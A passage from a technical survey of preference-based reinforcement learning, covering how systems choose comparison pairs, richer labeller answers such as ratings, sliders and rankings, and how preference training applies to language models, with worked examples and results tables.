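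Tasks with several stages are especially hard to start. A labeller cannot show where a block should go until the arm has learned to pick one up. For their hardest arm tasks, Lee and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 synthetic comparisons. A person taking four seconds per comparison would need about 56 hours to answer that many, and about an hour and a half to answer the 1,400 in the walking tasks.

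Hejna and Sadigh used knowledge from other tasks instead. They trained a reward model on 1.5 million synthetic comparisons from ten earlier robot-arm tasks, so that a few new answers would be enough to adapt it. Agents trained with the adapted model solved almost all of six new tasks, using a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE. The method needed no demonstrations of the new tasks, but it did need working policies and true rewards for the old ones. The old tasks can also mislead the agent. A robot arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE's agent began to learn this from human answers, but the adapted reward model rewarded grasping the handle first.

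### Pairs that divide the reward models

The 2017 system chose pairs from its pool of clips by *disagreement sampling*, keeping those on which its three reward models disagreed most. Suppose the models estimate that clip 1's return exceeds clip 2's by $-1$, 0 and 1. They give clip 1 a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of winning, so either answer will contradict at least one of them. If the estimates are instead 2, 3 and 4, the chances are 88%, 95% and 98%, and the expected answer would change the models very little. Disagreement sampling selects the first pair.

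The models' predictions never differ for two identical clips, because each model gives both clips the same return and predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred. PEBBLE's usual rule is more likely to select such a pair, because it chooses the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even. Identical clips get the highest possible score under this rule, as they do under volume removal.

With a synthetic labeller, both rules did better than random selection in the Quadruped task but made no difference for two simpler walking and running robots. In the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues found that the rules helped little with closing a drawer or opening a window, but usually helped somewhat with harder tasks. Hejna and Sadigh found that disagreement sampling clearly helped with opening a drawer but had no effect in some other tasks.

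None of this helps with the first batch, whose clips come from the least trained policy. Before the labeller has answered any questions, separately trained reward models differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement doesn't reflect what the labeller wants. Even Hejna and Sadigh, whose reward models had already learned from other tasks, chose the first batch at random.

### Why these pairs can be hard for people

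The identical-looking pairs in Hejna and Sadigh's human tests came from disagreement sampling. Mu and colleagues, who developed S-EPOA, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each reward model's estimate of a clip's return is the true return plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and have the same typical size for every clip. Under these assumptions, disagreement is greatest when the two clips' true returns are equal. In the example above, the models' errors are $-1$, 0 and 1 for both pairs, but the predictions span 46 percentage points when the true difference is 0 and only 10 when it is 3.

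The proof concerns clips with similar returns, which may look quite different. If two clips are nearly identical, a reward model will probably make nearly the same error on both. The proof assumes independent errors, but these cancel out, and the disagreement disappears. The proof better fits pairs that show two different failures of about equal value, which people can tell apart but may be unable to rank. The pairs that looked identical to people may instead have arisen because the reward models reacted strongly to small differences in joint position that nobody would notice in a video.

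Besides adding the skip key, Hejna and Sadigh chose half of the pairs at random in the two arm tasks. One experienced user gave 64 answers per policy for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, including skipped pairs. PEBBLE failed to learn to close the window. With the adapted reward model, the user skipped fewer pairs in both tasks and answered correctly more often.

Both conditions used the same skip key and the same proportion of random pairs, so these features can't explain the difference. The adapted reward model led the arm to objects early on. Near the end of training, one of its pairs showed a closed window next to an open one, while PEBBLE's pair from the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The pairs became clearer because the behaviour was better. The study did not test the skip key or the random pairs on their own, so it is unclear how much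 they helped.

In a separate test, four users each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a point. Hejna and Sadigh's method worked well when at least about 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward, but its performance declined below that level.

### Comparing different skills

S-EPOA changes both the exploration and the choice of pairs. Mu and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded only for visiting new states covers a lot of ground without developing behaviours that people can tell apart. Their policy therefore has an additional input $z$, a list of ten numbers that identifies a *skill*. During exploration, the agent receives the reward

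$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s),$$

where $q(s \mid z)$ is the estimated probability of reaching state $s$ with skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is its probability over all skills. If a pose is four times as likely with one skill as it is overall, the agent earns $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, for reaching it with that skill. If every skill leaves the robot lying on the floor, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The agent does best when each skill leads to states that the others rarely reach.

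When the comparisons start, another network predicts the return $R$ of each skill under the current reward model. The program scores a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ as

$$\left(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + \text{disagreement}\right),$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with a skill difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores $1.8 \times 1.3 = 2.34$. It beats a pair with a difference of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.9, which scores 2.09. Early in training, the predicted returns are no better than the reward model they come from, so this part of the score may mean little. What can help from the start is that different skills should look different.

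Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA with a simulated labeller that guesses when two clips come from trajectories with similar returns. In their tests of pair selection, returns counted as similar if they differed by less than 30% of the recent average. S-EPOA's skill-based selection raised the share of distinguishable pairs from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged walker. For a running quadruped, the share rose only from 25% to 29%. In all four tasks, the labeller still guessed on more than half of the pairs.

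S-EPOA outperformed PEBBLE and several later methods in most tasks, but it had also explored for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps, compared with PEBBLE's 9,000. In an ablation on the running quadruped, the long exploration helped a great deal with either method of choosing pairs, and skill-based selection added a further gain. The tests also provide little evidence about how labellers cope with a near-random policy. The smallest difference the simulated labeller can detect is a percentage of the average return, so when the policy earns almost nothing, the labeller can detect almost any difference.

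### Learning from declined comparisons

When a labeller declines to choose between two clips, most systems discard the comparison. CLARIFY, a method Mu and colleagues introduced in another paper in 2025, uses these comparisons to learn which pairs people can judge. A network converts each clip into 16 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Training moves two clips apart if a labeller chose between them and closer together if the labeller declined. It also gathers winning clips in one area and losing clips in another.

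To choose new pairs, the program checks how often labellers answered earlier pairs at each distance on the map. It mostly keeps candidate pairs at distances where labellers usually answered, then picks the ones on which the reward models disagree most.

The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, which uses disagreement alone. The simulated labeller declined a pair if the two clips' returns differed by less than a set percentage of an average clip's return. This percentage, the paper's *skip rate*, was either 50% or 70%. Each number is an average success rate over six runs with a budget of 1,000 comparisons.

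| Task | True reward | OPRL, skip rate 0.5 | CLARIFY, 0.5 | OPRL, 0.7 | CLARIFY, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 95% | 8% | 29% | 7% | 18% |
| Turn a dial | 77% | 57% | 78% | 63% | 79% |
| Open a drawer | 99% | 73% | 84% | 47% | 79% |
| Pull a handle | 99% | 84% | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| Hammer a nail | 72% | 15% | 27% | 5% | 29% |
| Insert a peg | 88% | 22% | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| Sweep an object into place | 79% | 61% | 68% | 52% | 60% |
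| Average | 87% | 46% | 58% | 40% | 55% |

CLARIFY did better overall, but on three of the tasks (the box, the nail and the peg) it still did far worse than an agent trained on the true reward.

Disagreement sampling can backfire badly, as separate measurements at the lower skip rate show. In the hammering task, the simulated labeller answered only 13% of the pairs that OPRL chose, compared with 50% for a simpler baseline and 63% for CLARIFY. OPRL had the lowest share in all four tasks that Mu and colleagues measured. It still trained better policies than the simpler baseline, so the few answers it received may have been more useful. That comparison is uncertain because the team reports two different success rates for the baseline at turning the dial, 14% and 57%, under what appear to be the same conditions.

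Success fell when the program simply chose the clearest pairs, those at the distances where an answer was most likely. It dropped from 78% to 61% for turning the dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping. The researchers suspect that the chosen pairs were too similar, so the reward model kept learning the same thing from the answers.

In the walking task with human labellers described earlier, CLARIFY's clearer pairs also led to better walking. Its average return was 421, compared with 266 for OPRL. The labellers were members of the research team.

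These experiments cannot show whether CLARIFY would help with a near-random policy, because all the clips came from a fixed dataset. The policy was trained only after the labelling had ended, so the comparisons could neither improve the pool of clips nor trap the agent in poor behaviour. The datasets were recordings of an agent's experience in training, and longer recordings generally included better behaviour. For three of the tasks, Mu and colleagues used longer recordings than an earlier study to keep every method from failing, such as 900,000 steps instead of 800,000 for closing the box. Selection thus appears to need a pool that already contains some good behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say that fixed datasets in general only move the problem of exploration to whoever collects the data.

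### Asking for the most information

Disagreement is a rough substitute for the mutual information between a person's answer and the reward. A program can instead calculate the mutual information directly, using a set of possible rewards that fit the answers so far. It shows the person the pair with the highest mutual information, then uses the answer to update the set. Bıyık and colleagues recommend this rule because it avoids pairs that a person could only guess at.

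If the three reward models in the earlier example are equally likely to be right, comparing the pair with predictions of 27%, 50% and 73% provides about 0.11 bits of information. Comparing the pair with predictions of 88%, 95% and 98% provides about 0.02 bits. The first pair therefore scores about five times as high as the second under the information rule, but about 20 times as high when disagreement is measured as variance. This makes the information rule more likely than the variance rule to select pairs with fairly predictable answers, which are often easier for a person to judge.

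However, the calculation only includes the labeller errors that its designers thought of. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make few mistakes when returns differ a lot. If a large difference in return comes from something people can't see, such as the torque in a joint, the program will wrongly treat the pair as easy to judge. To avoid this, it needs data on which pairs people can judge, such as CLARIFY's record of the pairs they declined.

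The most ambitious proposal lets uncertainty about the reward decide where the agent explores. The algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues repeats four steps.

1. It estimates the reward's weights from the answers so far.
2. It draws random weights around this estimate, varying them most in the directions that the comparisons have tested least.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy to do well under the drawn weights.
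4. The labeller compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

The two-legged robot in the earlier example had only fallen over. If the algorithm has seen 1,000 pairs whose landings differ by 2 and whose strides do not differ, and its regularisation setting is 1, its random weights for stride length vary about 63 times as much as those for landing. Many draws of the weights will therefore strongly reward long strides. A policy trained on one of these draws would try to walk, although no clip had shown walking, and the next comparison would show whether the labeller approves.

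Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the policies' average shortfall from the best possible return shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. A second version collects many pairs at once and picks an informative set using *experimental design*, the statistical theory of choosing measurements. People can then label the pairs in parallel, and the team reports similar performance with far fewer comparisons.

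This guarantee assumes a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights. For the two-legged robot, the algorithm would have to learn to walk as soon as the reward favors long strides. Such an algorithm may exist for a simple simulated robot, but in a task like Montezuma's Revenge the agents failed even with the true reward. The theory shows how to choose what the agent should try next, assuming the agent can learn to do it.

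### What the pool does not contain

Selecting pairs well can only make better use of existing clips. The 2017 system considered ten times as many pairs as it showed the labeller, so a batch of 500 came from 5,000 candidates, or 10,000 clips. If 1% of the clips show the arm pressing the button, about 99 candidate pairs contain one success and one failure. A perfect selection rule could include all of them in the batch, whereas random selection would include about ten. But the rule would have to detect button presses before the reward model had learned to score them higher.

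If one clip in 10,000 shows a success, the pool will contain one useful candidate pair on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Adding more candidates improves the odds only if the extra clips come from new behaviour. If the arm has never touched the button, there are no useful pairs for any selection rule to find.

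## Do richer answers than "left" or "right" help?

Even when both clips in a pair show failures, the labeller can say more than which clip is better. Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer. In the left clip, the gripper stops 3 centimetres short of the handle with its fingers closed. In the right clip, it passes 10 centimetres above the handle with its fingers open. The drawer stays shut in both.

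| Kind of answer | What a labeller might answer | What the system can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | "Equally good" | The two returns are close |
| Declined comparison | "Can't tell" | Usually nothing |
| Incomparable | "Left is closer, but right is readier to grip" | Two aims conflict in this pair |
| Rating | "Both very bad" | Both are worse than any clip with a higher rating |
| Strength of preference | "Left, but only slightly" | The rough size of the difference |
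| Ranking | "An arm touching the handle, then left, then right" | Three comparisons at once |
| Closeness to the goal | "The left gripper is closer" | Where to explore next |
| Correction | The labeller guides the gripper onto the handle | A movement the policy had not produced |

Judging closeness and correcting the movement can bring the arm to the handle. The other answers only get more out of the two misses.

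### Ties and refusals

The benchmark *B-Pref* tests ties and refusals with simulated labellers. Each one is a perfect labeller with one imperfection added:

- *Skip* discards the pair if both returns are below a threshold.
- *Equal* answers "tie" if the returns differ by less than a threshold.
- *Mistake* gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- *Stochastic* picks a winner with the Bradley–Terry probability.

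Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average clip return, so they rise as the policy improves. Suppose the two misses have returns of 0.45 and 0.30. Early in training, when the average return is 1, the threshold is 0.1 and both Skip and Equal choose the left clip. Once the average reaches 5, the threshold is 0.5, and Skip discards the same pair while Equal labels it a tie. So these labellers are no stricter with a near-random policy than with a good one.

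On Quadruped, the four-legged walking task, agents learned better from Skip or Equal than from the perfect labeller, which always had to choose a winner. They often learned poorly from Mistake and Stochastic. Allowing for some errors when training the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did, barely helped when 10% of the answers were wrong.

Discarding correct answers probably helps because a forced choice makes a trivial difference look important, as with Metcalf and colleagues' crowd. *B-Pref* does not test this explanation, but it shows that an agent can learn well from many ties. When the program chose the pairs for which its reward models' predictions were most uncertain, Equal marked more pairs as ties than under other selection methods, yet the agents earned higher returns.

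The benchmark defines a skip as a response to two clips that both lack the desired behaviour, but its discussion of the results refers to skipping "similar behaviors". The rule does not depend on similarity, since it keeps two nearly identical good clips and discards two very different bad ones. The Quadruped result therefore supports discarding the worst pairs rather than those that look alike.

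Even that conclusion is uncertain for a near-random policy, because every agent first explored without a task, for 10,000 steps with PEBBLE and 32,000 with the 2017 method. All the tasks also had dense rewards, which change at nearly every step. With a sparse reward, an untrained policy might earn nothing, so the thresholds would be zero and both Skip and Equal would have to pick a winner arbitrarily.

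The Skip and Equal labellers also never misjudge a pair, because each labeller has only one imperfection. A person who can't decide between two misses might guess if forced to choose, so the option to skip or call a tie could help people more than it helped these labellers.

If many early pairs are hardly worth judging, developers could also ask for fewer comparisons early on. *B-Pref* doubled and halved the size of the first batches while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. With a perfect labeller, this made little difference in most tasks.

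### When each clip is better in a different way

A labeller who presses "can't tell" may have understood both clips but found each better in a different way. For example, the gripper in the left clip may be closer to the handle, while the one in the right clip has its fingers open, ready to grip. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" as a separate answer that carries information.

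Their model gives each clip one return per objective. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the left clip's lead in each. The four possible answers then have these scores:

$$\text{left: } \tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{right: } -\tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{tie: } \alpha \qquad \text{incomparable: } \gamma\,\tfrac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}} + \beta$$

The probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the labeller calls a tie or a conflict, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive they are to conflicts. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the left arm is ahead by 2 in distance but behind by 2 in readiness to grip. The labeller then answers "incomparable" 78% of the time and "tie" 13% of the time. If the arms are equal in both respects, "tie" becomes the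 most likely answer, at 48%.

The model covers only real conflicts between objectives. Drago and colleagues set aside refusals that come from an unclear question or a confused labeller, which are probably more common when both arms are flailing. The developers also have to know the number of objectives in advance. With two or more objectives, no model that meets the paper's requirements has a convex loss, so training may settle on a poor fit even when a better one exists.

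### Rating one clip at a time

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that labellers who only compare clips cannot say "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" In their method, the labeller watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad" or "good".

To predict the ratings, the program rescales the predicted returns of all rated clips to run from 0 to 1. It then places a boundary so that the number of clips below it matches the number the labeller called bad. If the labeller called 90 out of 100 clips bad, the boundary lies between the 90th and 91st lowest predicted returns. With two classes, the paper's formula simplifies to

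$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(b - \tilde{R})}},$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the clip's rescaled return, $b$ is the boundary and $k$ reflects how consistently the labeller rates. With $k = 30$, a clip 0.1 below the boundary has a 95% chance of a "bad" rating. This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, but with the clip competing against a boundary instead of another clip.

Ratings can help the reward model rank clips that the labeller never sees together. Suppose the labeller rates both misses "bad" in the first hour and a half-open drawer "good" in the third hour. The reward model can then learn that the half-open drawer is better than either miss. With comparisons, it would need a chain of pairs linking them.

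However, if every early clip gets the same rating, the ratings can't show which failed attempt is more promising. The rescaling also hides how bad the clips are, because the clip with the highest predicted return is scaled to 1 even when the labeller rated every clip bad. White and colleagues acknowledge that ratings and comparisons both work less well when no clip shows good behaviour.

In a test of the method, 20 people each taught a simulated robot by rating clips for half an hour and comparing clips for another half hour. Each clip could get one of only two ratings. For a running "cheetah" and a swimming robot, the results with ratings were similar to or better than those with comparisons. The advantage of ratings was clearer among the three most successful people in each task, but this is weak evidence because those people were chosen by their results.

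More classes did not always help. In tests with synthetic labellers, five or six classes worked better than comparisons for a two-legged walker, but for Quadruped, only two or three classes did. The class boundaries divided the largest possible range of returns evenly, so with six classes, a robot earning less than a sixth of the maximum would get the lowest rating for every clip.

On average, people made 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating but covered two clips, so in half an hour a person would rate about 421 clips or compare about 522. Comparing can therefore cover more clips in the same time, which helps when the aim is to find a rare success among many failures. For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips were so similar, so rating covered more clips.

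Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people find it easier to give them consistently. This is a serious objection to scores at the start of training, when people have seen little to judge against. A labeller who has seen only flailing might rate the arm in the left clip "good" for getting close to the handle, then rate the same movement "bad" after seeing a drawer open. The labeller's preference between the left clip and the right one, which also shows a miss, could stay the same.

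The user study does not settle whether richer answers help. Participants first watched sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour, which gave them a standard to rate against, and they rated for only half an hour. White and colleagues left it to future work to measure how consistent people are. Early comparisons can be inconsistent too, as the low agreement in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd showed. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later, because comparisons can separate clips that have the same rating.

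Low ratings could also guide the policy directly. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a good policy should differ more from low-rated clips than from high-rated ones. For an arm that has only missed, this rules out some movements, but most of the many that remain would also miss.

### How much better is one clip?

A slider lets the labeller show how strongly they prefer one clip. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the slider runs from $-1$ to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. Its position is proportional to the difference in reward until that difference is large enough for the user to move the slider all the way.

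Suppose the left arm leads by 2 in closeness and trails by 1 in readiness to grip, and the weights for these features are $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the labeller answers "left" without error, the system learns only that

$$2w_1 - w_2 \geq 0.$$

Suppose that a difference of 5 would move the slider all the way, and the labeller moves it to 0.2. The system then learns that $2w_1 - w_2 = 0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The answer "left" rules out half of the plane of possible weights, while the slider answer rules out everything except a line.

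Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions and error-free answers, the worst-case error with a slider is never larger than with plain choices. They also report that the slider improved learning when they tested it with people and a real robot arm that served drinks. But the robot used a motion planner that could already find the best path for any given weights, so its paths were nothing like those of a near-random policy.

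The slider adds least when two failures are almost equally bad. If the difference were 0.2 instead of 1, the exact position would be 0.04, and a slider with steps of 0.1 would stay in the middle. The program also has to learn what difference each user considers large. Someone who has seen only misses might move the slider a long way for a difference of a few centimetres, then move it less after seeing a drawer open.

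### Ranking several clips

A labeller can also rank three or more clips. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings by treating them as if the labeller picks the best clip, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Suppose an arm that touches the handle has a predicted return of 2, the left miss has 1 and the right miss has 0. The model gives the first arm a 67% chance of being picked first and the left miss a 73% chance of beating the right one, so this ranking has a probability of $0.67 \times 0.73$, or 49%.

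A ranking of three clips contains three comparisons, and a ranking of five contains ten. But ranking does not make successes easier to find. If 1% of clips show a success, a group of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one and a pair has a 2% chance, so the chance per clip is about the same.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared rankings with pairwise comparisons in three simulated robot-arm tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, judged still images instead of clips. Each agent explored for 9,000 steps before the first request for feedback and trained for 100,000 steps in total. The table shows the average final success rate over five runs.

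| Source of reward | Requests to the model | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, with a written analysis first | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of 3 | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4 | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5 | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | None | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The 728 rankings of five images contained up to 7,280 comparisons, ten times as many as the pairs, but they brought no consistent gain. Results also varied so much between runs that many of the differences could be due to chance.

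Whether the reward model used each ranking whole or split it into pairs made no reliable difference. On the button-pressing task, rankings of five led to 26% success when kept whole and 7% when split, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Katkuri and colleagues also cut the requests to 182, with one ranking of three images per round. Agents then opened the drawer 49% of the time on average, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. The rankings therefore did not make up for having fewer requests.

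These results come from a model that views all the images in one request. A person would have to watch several clips and remember them, and Katkuri and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to rank clips with subtle differences. A labeller who can barely choose between two misses might mostly guess when asked to rank five.

### Which position is closer to the goal?

The remaining kinds of answer can change what the agent does next. In the drawer example, the left gripper is 3 centimetres from the handle, so it would make sense for the arm to return there and try something new. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called HuGE that does this in four steps.

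1. The labeller sees two states the agent has reached, along with the goal, and picks the closer one or answers "I don't know".
2. A network learns from these answers to estimate how far each state is from the goal.
3. The program picks an earlier state, favouring those that seem close to the goal. The policy returns to it and then acts at random.
4. The policy learns from the resulting movements by treating the states it reached as if they had been its goals.

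If the network estimates distances of 1 for the left gripper and 3 for the right, the standard formula with a setting of 1 makes the program choose the left position about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as often as the right. Random movements from the left position are far more likely to touch the handle than those from the arm's starting position. The last step, *hindsight relabelling*, also makes failures useful. A movement that ends 3 centimetres short of the handle has not opened the drawer, but it is a successful example of reaching the point where it stopped.

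In HuGE, the answers affect only where the agent explores, so a wrong answer wastes time without becoming part of the reward. The agent earns nothing by returning to the same spot, unlike an agent in one of Ibarz and colleagues' reward pits, which could earn reward by repeating a promising movement forever. Torne and colleagues found that adding a lot of noise to the answers slowed learning but did not prevent success.

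In six simulated tasks with synthetic answers, HuGE did better than a method that turned the answers into a reward. The team also recruited 109 acquaintances, who gave 2,678 answers to help a simulated arm open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in a kitchen. The arm learned better from these answers than from synthetic ones. People typically gave 30 answers in under two minutes, so all 2,678 would have taken less than three hours.

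This method suits early training because a labeller can compare two positions even if both movements failed. But it needs a goal that the system can represent as a state, such as an open drawer. It would be harder to use for a backflip, where the start and end positions look much the same. The policy also has to be able to return to the promising position.

In the team's tests on a real robot, the robot first learned from five recordings of each task, so it did not start from random behaviour. It then used about 130 answers to learn to pick up and place objects, and 150 to learn to draw. Training took six hours for drawing. For picking and placing, the paper gives two figures, 20 hours and 30 hours.

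### Corrections and explanations

A correction supplies better behaviour directly. The labeller might take hold of the left arm, open its fingers and guide it onto the handle. The system could then treat the guided movement as preferred to the original, train the policy to copy it, or do both.

The arm usually gets closer to the goal during one of HuGE's recordings, so the program can assume that later states are closer than earlier ones. A single guided movement with 50 states would therefore provide 1,225 comparisons that nobody has to label. In simulation, HuGE needed far fewer steps when it started from five imperfect recordings. These were full demonstrations, and a correction that covers only the last few centimetres would presumably help less.

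Corrections help only if they improve the behaviour, and the language model's edits in Wang and colleagues' experiments may not always have done so. Someone guiding a robot arm by hand can see whether the drawer opens, but moving it through the task takes more skill and time than pressing a key.

Verbal explanations require less skill. A labeller may answer "left" because they want the gripper close to the handle or because they like closed fingers. "Left, because it's closer" suggests the first reason, provided the system can connect "closer" to something it measures. Such an explanation adds information about the same poor clip, whereas an instruction such as "open your fingers and move down" could lead to new behaviour. But a near-random policy cannot understand and carry out that instruction without some other training. Torne and colleagues list language and physical corrections as future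 work for HuGE.

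## Does the same problem arise with language models?

A robot arm with random weights cannot act on a sentence such as "open your fingers and move down", but a language model can often follow written instructions before anyone has compared two of its responses. A language model's policy chooses the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and a complete response takes the place of a clip. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have about a 1 in $10^{50}$ chance of writing any particular ten-token sentence. Before asking for comparisons, developers *pre-train* the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The model can learn from every token in the collection, so it can improve without a labeller having to spot a good sentence produced by chance.

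A pre-trained model writes coherent text, though it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on instructions paired with good responses, which serve the same purpose as demonstrations in games and robotics.

### Fine-tuning before preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made a three-stage sequence standard. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers fine-tune the model on good responses, train a reward model on people's comparisons of the fine-tuned model's responses, and then train the policy on that reward. Even the first comparisons are therefore between responses from a policy that attempts the task.

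Current practice keeps the same order of training but often doesn't use human comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger reasoning model scored 66.2% after the first stage, 70.7% after the second and 72.5% after the third. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 83.9% after the first stage to 80.6% after the second, then rose to 89.0% after the third.

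Other developers also avoid collecting new human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that takes its reward from an existing reward model. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers use only automatic checks after fine-tuning, because a program can verify the answer to every training prompt.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, tested what happens when preference training comes without fine-tuning. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO puts the following quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a clip's return:

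$$R = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_0(\text{response})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's current probability of giving the response, and $\pi_0$ is its probability of giving that response before preference training. The value of $\beta$ was 0.1. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the difference in $R$ is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or 0.14, and the predicted chance of the right choice rises from 50% to 53%.

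The pairs came from a dataset in which four other models had responded to each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 had scored the responses. GPT-4 also graded the trained models, so no person judged the responses at either stage. The table shows each model's average score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions, and its share of wins against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval.

| Training of the same pre-trained model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
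|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 4.76 | 31% |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 86% |
| Fine-tuning, then more fine-tuning on the winning responses | 6.19 | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 7.00 | 86% |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without fine-tuning, models cannot learn from feedback at all. Their own example suggests a narrower problem, which is that the model had not learned the format of a chat. When asked about overtaking someone in a race, the model without fine-tuning gave the same correct answer as the fully trained one, but then kept adding empty turns of conversation.

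Poor comparisons cannot explain this failure, because the pairs were the same with and without fine-tuning and showed competent responses from other models. Both responses in a pair presumably ended where they should, so preferring one over the other could not teach the model when to stop. Comparisons of the two-legged robot's falls had the same limitation, because none of the falls included a stride. An experiment closer to the robot's situation would have to compare the untuned model's own responses.

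### When every answer is wrong

Even a well-trained model can fail every attempt at a hard enough problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs of its answers contain one right and one wrong answer, as with the robot arm and its button. But wrong answers to a mathematics problem may differ in how wrong they are. For example, if the shortest route has length 5, a route of length 8 is closer to it than a route of length 11.

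In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can rank wrong answers by how wrong they are. They had three models answer questions in four areas, removed every correct answer, and measured how wrong the rest were with a separate formula for each area. These formulas calculated, for example, the extra length of a route, the share of blanks filled incorrectly or the share of unsupported facts in a biography. The language models that judged the answers did not see these measurements.

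Across all methods, the judges ranked 55% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, it was right 56% of the time, and two weaker models did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 62% when the team discarded pairs on which GPT-4o's choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed. The best result, 71%, came from having GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and keeping only the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps in score, so much of the improvement came from leaving out the closer pairs.

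GPT-4o was about 20% less accurate at ranking its own wrong answers than at ranking those of the other models. This is probably because a model tends to fail on problems it does not understand, so it has little basis for judging which wrong answer is closer to correct. Models that gave better answers also tended to be better judges. This is a problem for developers who want to improve the strongest available model, because no better model exists to rank its failures.

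Training on these rankings still helped. Yao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on sets of 4,000 pairs of wrong answers, and its share of correct answers rose by 4.5 percentage points on average. On shortest-route problems, training on Llama's own wrong answers, ranked by GPT-4o's scores, raised the share from 14% to 29%, while pairs of one right and one wrong answer raised it only to 15%. But on the fill-in-the-blanks questions, pairs with a right answer raised the share from 56% to 81%, while no set of wrong-only pairs raised it above 63%. Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the individual results are uncertain.

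More accurate rankings did not reliably lead to more correct answers. On shortest routes, training on pairs of Llama's answers that the team ranked by true length raised the share of correct answers to only 18%. The pairs with the largest gaps in GPT-4o's scores may have been more useful for training, despite some wrong labels, because their answers differed more.

### "Both are bad"

People face pairs of poor answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and read responses from two anonymous language models. They can choose either response, call a tie or vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million of these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024, and all compared models whose versions did not change. Voters picked a winner in 63.9% of votes, called a tie in 19.0% and rejected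 both responses in 17.1%.

A "both are bad" vote does not mean that the voter saw no difference. Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a threshold $r$ and rejects both responses when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the qualities that the voter sees in them. If the qualities are 3 and 1, a voter with a threshold of 2 chooses the first response, and one with a threshold of 5 rejects both. The second voter could have ranked the responses too, but the vote doesn't record that ranking.

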